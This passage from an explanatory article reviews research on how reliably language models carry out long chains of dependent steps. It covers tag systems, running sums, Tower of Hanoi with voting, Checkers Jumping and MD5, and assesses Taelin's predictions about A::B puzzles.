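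A commenter suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service was an inferior substitute for real retraining, and suggested filling the prompt with examples instead. Järviniemi replied with results from prompts containing 50 examples. For functions on just six numbers, GPT-3.5 got about 60% right with two function applications, compared with about 20% for guessing, and did poorly with three. He concluded that fine-tuning brought out considerably more ability than examples in the prompt did, though he thought it elicited skills the model already had rather than teaching new ones.

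Opus had roughly the same number of examples and did far better on a task with many more steps. But its examples showed every intermediate row, and each row it wrote became input for the next, so it never had to do more than one rewrite at a time. Much larger models show the same gap between answering at once and writing out the steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion weights, could not reliably add up more than six looked-up numbers when it had to answer at once. DeepSeek-R1, a "thinking" model trained to write long working before it answers, managed over 100.

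### Longer computations in a single answer

Tag systems are a closer match to the Opus experiment. A 2-tag system works much like the Lag systems in the universality proofs, but the first symbol alone decides what text goes on the end of the row, and each step deletes the first two symbols. Suppose that `B` and `E` both add `D`, and `C` adds `EEEDD`:

`B A E E C`

`E E C D`

`C D D`

`D E E E D D`

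A row in a 2-tag system can grow, unlike an A::B row, and 2-tag systems as a class are Turing-complete. Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, generated 100 of these systems with five symbols each and asked models to write out up to 30 steps. A model passed only if every row was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 94% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 69% and GPT-4.1 26%.

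Thinking did not always help. DeepSeek-R1 had a pass rate of 45%, compared with 82% for its non-thinking counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Wu and colleagues generally cut answers off at 16,384 tokens, so R1 may have reached the limit before finishing. They also replaced the letters with digits, Greek letters and signs such as `@` and `#`. Most models' scores varied with the symbols used, which supports the suspicion that awkward symbols were part of the difficulty in the A::B contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with all the symbol sets.

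Sinha and colleagues tested longer computations with simpler steps. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99, then a list of words whose numbers it had to add up. Each step consisted of looking up one word and adding its number. They searched for the longest list that each model could total correctly at least 80% of the time.

The last column below shows both sets of results as per-step error rates, assuming that the rate is constant and the model never corrects a mistake.

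| Model | Task | Success | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | tag system, 30 steps | 26% | 4.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | tag system, 30 steps | 69% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | tag system, 30 steps | 94% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | running sum, 120 steps | 80% | 0.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | running sum, 432 steps | 80% | 0.05% |
| GPT-5 | running sum, 2,176 steps | 80% | 0.01% |

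Only GPT-5 has an error rate below about 0.025%, the upper limit that 500 faultless runs imply for Opus, a much older model. The gap may be partly because A::B rows never get longer and Opus had dozens of complete worked examples in its prompt. It is also a reason to repeat the Opus test on documented rows.

GPT-5's figure probably overstates how long a computation it can carry out, because 2,176 additions may involve far fewer than 2,176 steps that depend on one another. A model can add the numbers in batches and combine the totals, a shortcut with no obvious equivalent in tag systems. Sinha and colleagues concede that their task is in theory parallelizable. In experiments by meemi and Järviniemi, even GPT-3.5 learned after fine-tuning to add about 50 numbers in one pass, although it could not get through six nested operations.

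### Whether errors are independent

All these conversions assume that a model is as likely to make a mistake at step 500 as at step 5. Wu and colleagues' data weakly suggest otherwise. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro continue ten tag-system computations until it made a mistake, up to a limit of 1,000 steps. The earliest failure came at step 16 and the latest at step 683. At a constant error rate of 0.2%, the chance of all ten runs failing by step 683 would be only about 6%.

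Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption by giving models one word per turn of a conversation and having them state the new total after each one, without writing out any working. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models tested, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its conversations. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, even when the researchers judged each turn only by whether the model had added correctly to its own previous total.

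Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew long or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, small models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone had some effect, while models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect. But even those large models did worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that it comes from the same tendency as in-context learning, in which a model continues the patterns in its prompt, whether those are correct rules or errors.

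Thinking models were an exception. At turn 100, Qwen3 with thinking switched on was as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. This may be because training rewarded it for correct answers rather than for continuing the text, or because the software removes its reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh.

Self-conditioning has limited relevance to A::B, because a run counts as a failure from its first uncorrected mistake, and errors in the history cannot cause the first one. The test with an error-free history is therefore the relevant one for predicting how long Opus could run without a mistake. Large models held up well for 100 turns in that test, but it does not show what happens after thousands. Self-conditioning makes recovery less likely, because a model that has made one mistake becomes more prone to make another.

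### One step per call

A tester can avoid any errors caused by long texts by starting a new conversation for every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

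They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model. Each call contained the strategy for the whole puzzle, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new positions. A program stored each result and passed it to the next call, much as in the proofs of universality, where the tape is outside the model. The program also threw away any answer that was badly formatted or ran past 750 tokens, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

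The program asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong answer in play, a rule that requires a lead of *k* votes picks the right answer with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

Meyerson and colleagues found error rates of around one in 1,000 for short answers. At that rate, voting has a dramatic effect:

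| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of a faultless solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single answer) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The system solved the puzzle without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so in theory the method could work for much longer tasks.

Voting relies on the model's repeated answers to the same question being independent. If the model tends to make the same mistake each time, more votes do not help. In a trial on 10,000 moves, Meyerson and colleagues asked for each move twice and found none that the model got wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would explain, especially before the program discarded long or malformed answers, and one move took 18 rounds to decide. The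 assumption of independence still held well enough for this puzzle.

It failed on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of *n* pieces face each other on a row and must trade places by sliding and jumping. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves and resembles the A::B rows in which every `A#` has to pass every `#B`. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) included the solution strategy in the prompt and asked for one move per call. The models made almost no mistakes on most moves, but on a few "hard steps" OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time once *n* reached 12, and so was GPT-5.2 when *n* was 15. Both ran at low reasoning effort.

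On such a step, voting lowers accuracy. If the model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it only 2% of the time. One bad step is enough to stop the computation, and an average error rate doesn't show whether there is one. The hard steps also differed a good deal from model to model, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the models rather than the puzzle.

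Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to restore some of the context. When the votes on a move disagreed, they had the model write out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before, and counted what those longer answers implied for the disputed move. A bad move often leads to trouble soon afterwards, so looking ahead can expose it. With this method o4-mini solved Checkers Jumping up to *n* = 13, or 195 moves, while one move per call failed beyond *n* = 11, or 143 moves. GPT-5.2 did better on the larger puzzles with no limit on moves per call than with a limit of one, so text that a model has already written can help it as well as cause errors.

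### Results from 2026

Many open models still fail at ordinary arithmetic when it runs to a few dozen steps. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 of them written procedures in which each line combines two earlier results, such as "S5 = S4 / S2". Average accuracy fell from 63% at five steps to 20% at 95 steps.

If the error rate per step were constant, a model that gets 63% of five-step procedures right would get about 0.015% of 95-step ones right, a far steeper fall than the one observed. The average probably declines more slowly because it mixes strong models with weak ones and easy operations with hard ones. Accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher on procedures with only addition or only subtraction than on those with only multiplication or only division, where intermediate results can become very large. Many of the failed outputs had no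 readable answer rather than a wrong one. The share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points, which could account for more than half of the drop in accuracy. Panda and colleagues tested open models of up to about a trillion weights but no commercial frontier models, so their figures don't cover the best models available.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on MD5, a computation that allows no shortcuts. MD5 is a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint by scrambling four 32-bit numbers in 64 rounds. The model had to carry it out through 196 calls to small programs, which did the arithmetic. It had to make the calls in order and copy the four numbers correctly from one call to the next.

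With one hosting provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint were correct, or 62%. Another 71 sessions produced none, because the model got stuck in a loop or stopped early, or because Pai and Xian had abandoned a development run. Counting all 71 as failures gives a success rate of 20%. The result also depended heavily on the software around the model. Runs typically failed within 12 to 24 calls when that software did not feed the model's earlier reasoning back in.

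Some of the mistakes followed a pattern. In seven of the longer runs, none of them successful, the model jumped from round 39 to round 48. A few runs also skipped rounds 24 to 31. Both gaps are the second half of a block of 16 rounds, so the model seems to lose its place at particular points in the procedure. An error rate per step describes this poorly, as it does the hard steps in Checkers Jumping.

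Pai and Xian also replaced the programs with a second copy of the model, which did the arithmetic, with a vote among three answers deciding the result. The two copies could still compute correct fingerprints together. Most failures still came from the copy that kept track of the numbers, and if that copy had made a mistake, correcting every arithmetic error did not fix the run.

Evidence on the newest commercial models comes from a different kind of task. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.1 working inside Anthropic's coding tool, scored roughly a fifth as high on 13-step chains as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's scores declined least when it worked inside OpenAI's coding tool. The models had to design working mechanisms, which is much harder than following a given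 rule, so the low scores are little guide to how they would do on A::B, but they do show that long chains of dependent steps remain difficult for current models. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, still treats it as an open question whether reliability over long tasks scales at all.

### What became of Taelin's predictions

Taelin predicted that no GPT would ever solve 20-symbol instances without running code. Before GPT-5 came out, traders in the play-money Manifold market *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* gave it a 79% chance. The market's terms were harder than the contest's because the rows had to have at least 20 symbols and the prompt had to be the one from Taelin's tweet, so nobody could give the model a carefully engineered method.

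The 2025 measurements suggest that the traders were right to be confident. The count of pairs that gives a maximum of 100 steps for a 20-symbol row also gives an average of at most 47.5 for a random one. A model with the error rate of 0.2% per step that Gemini 2.5 Pro showed on tag systems would solve at least 90% of random rows, which was the pass mark in Taelin's contest, and about 81% of those that take all 100 steps. This assumes that an A::B step is no harder than a tag-system step, which is plausible because both mostly involve copying a row with a small change. GPT-5's error rate on running sums was about 20 times lower, so it would have a wide margin even if A::B were several times harder for it than addition.

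Taelin also doubted that GPTs would ever prove hard theorems. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Each solved five of the six problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The result is evidence against his view that such models cannot sustain a long argument, but it does not test his prediction about theorems that take people years, since contestants get nine hours for the whole set.
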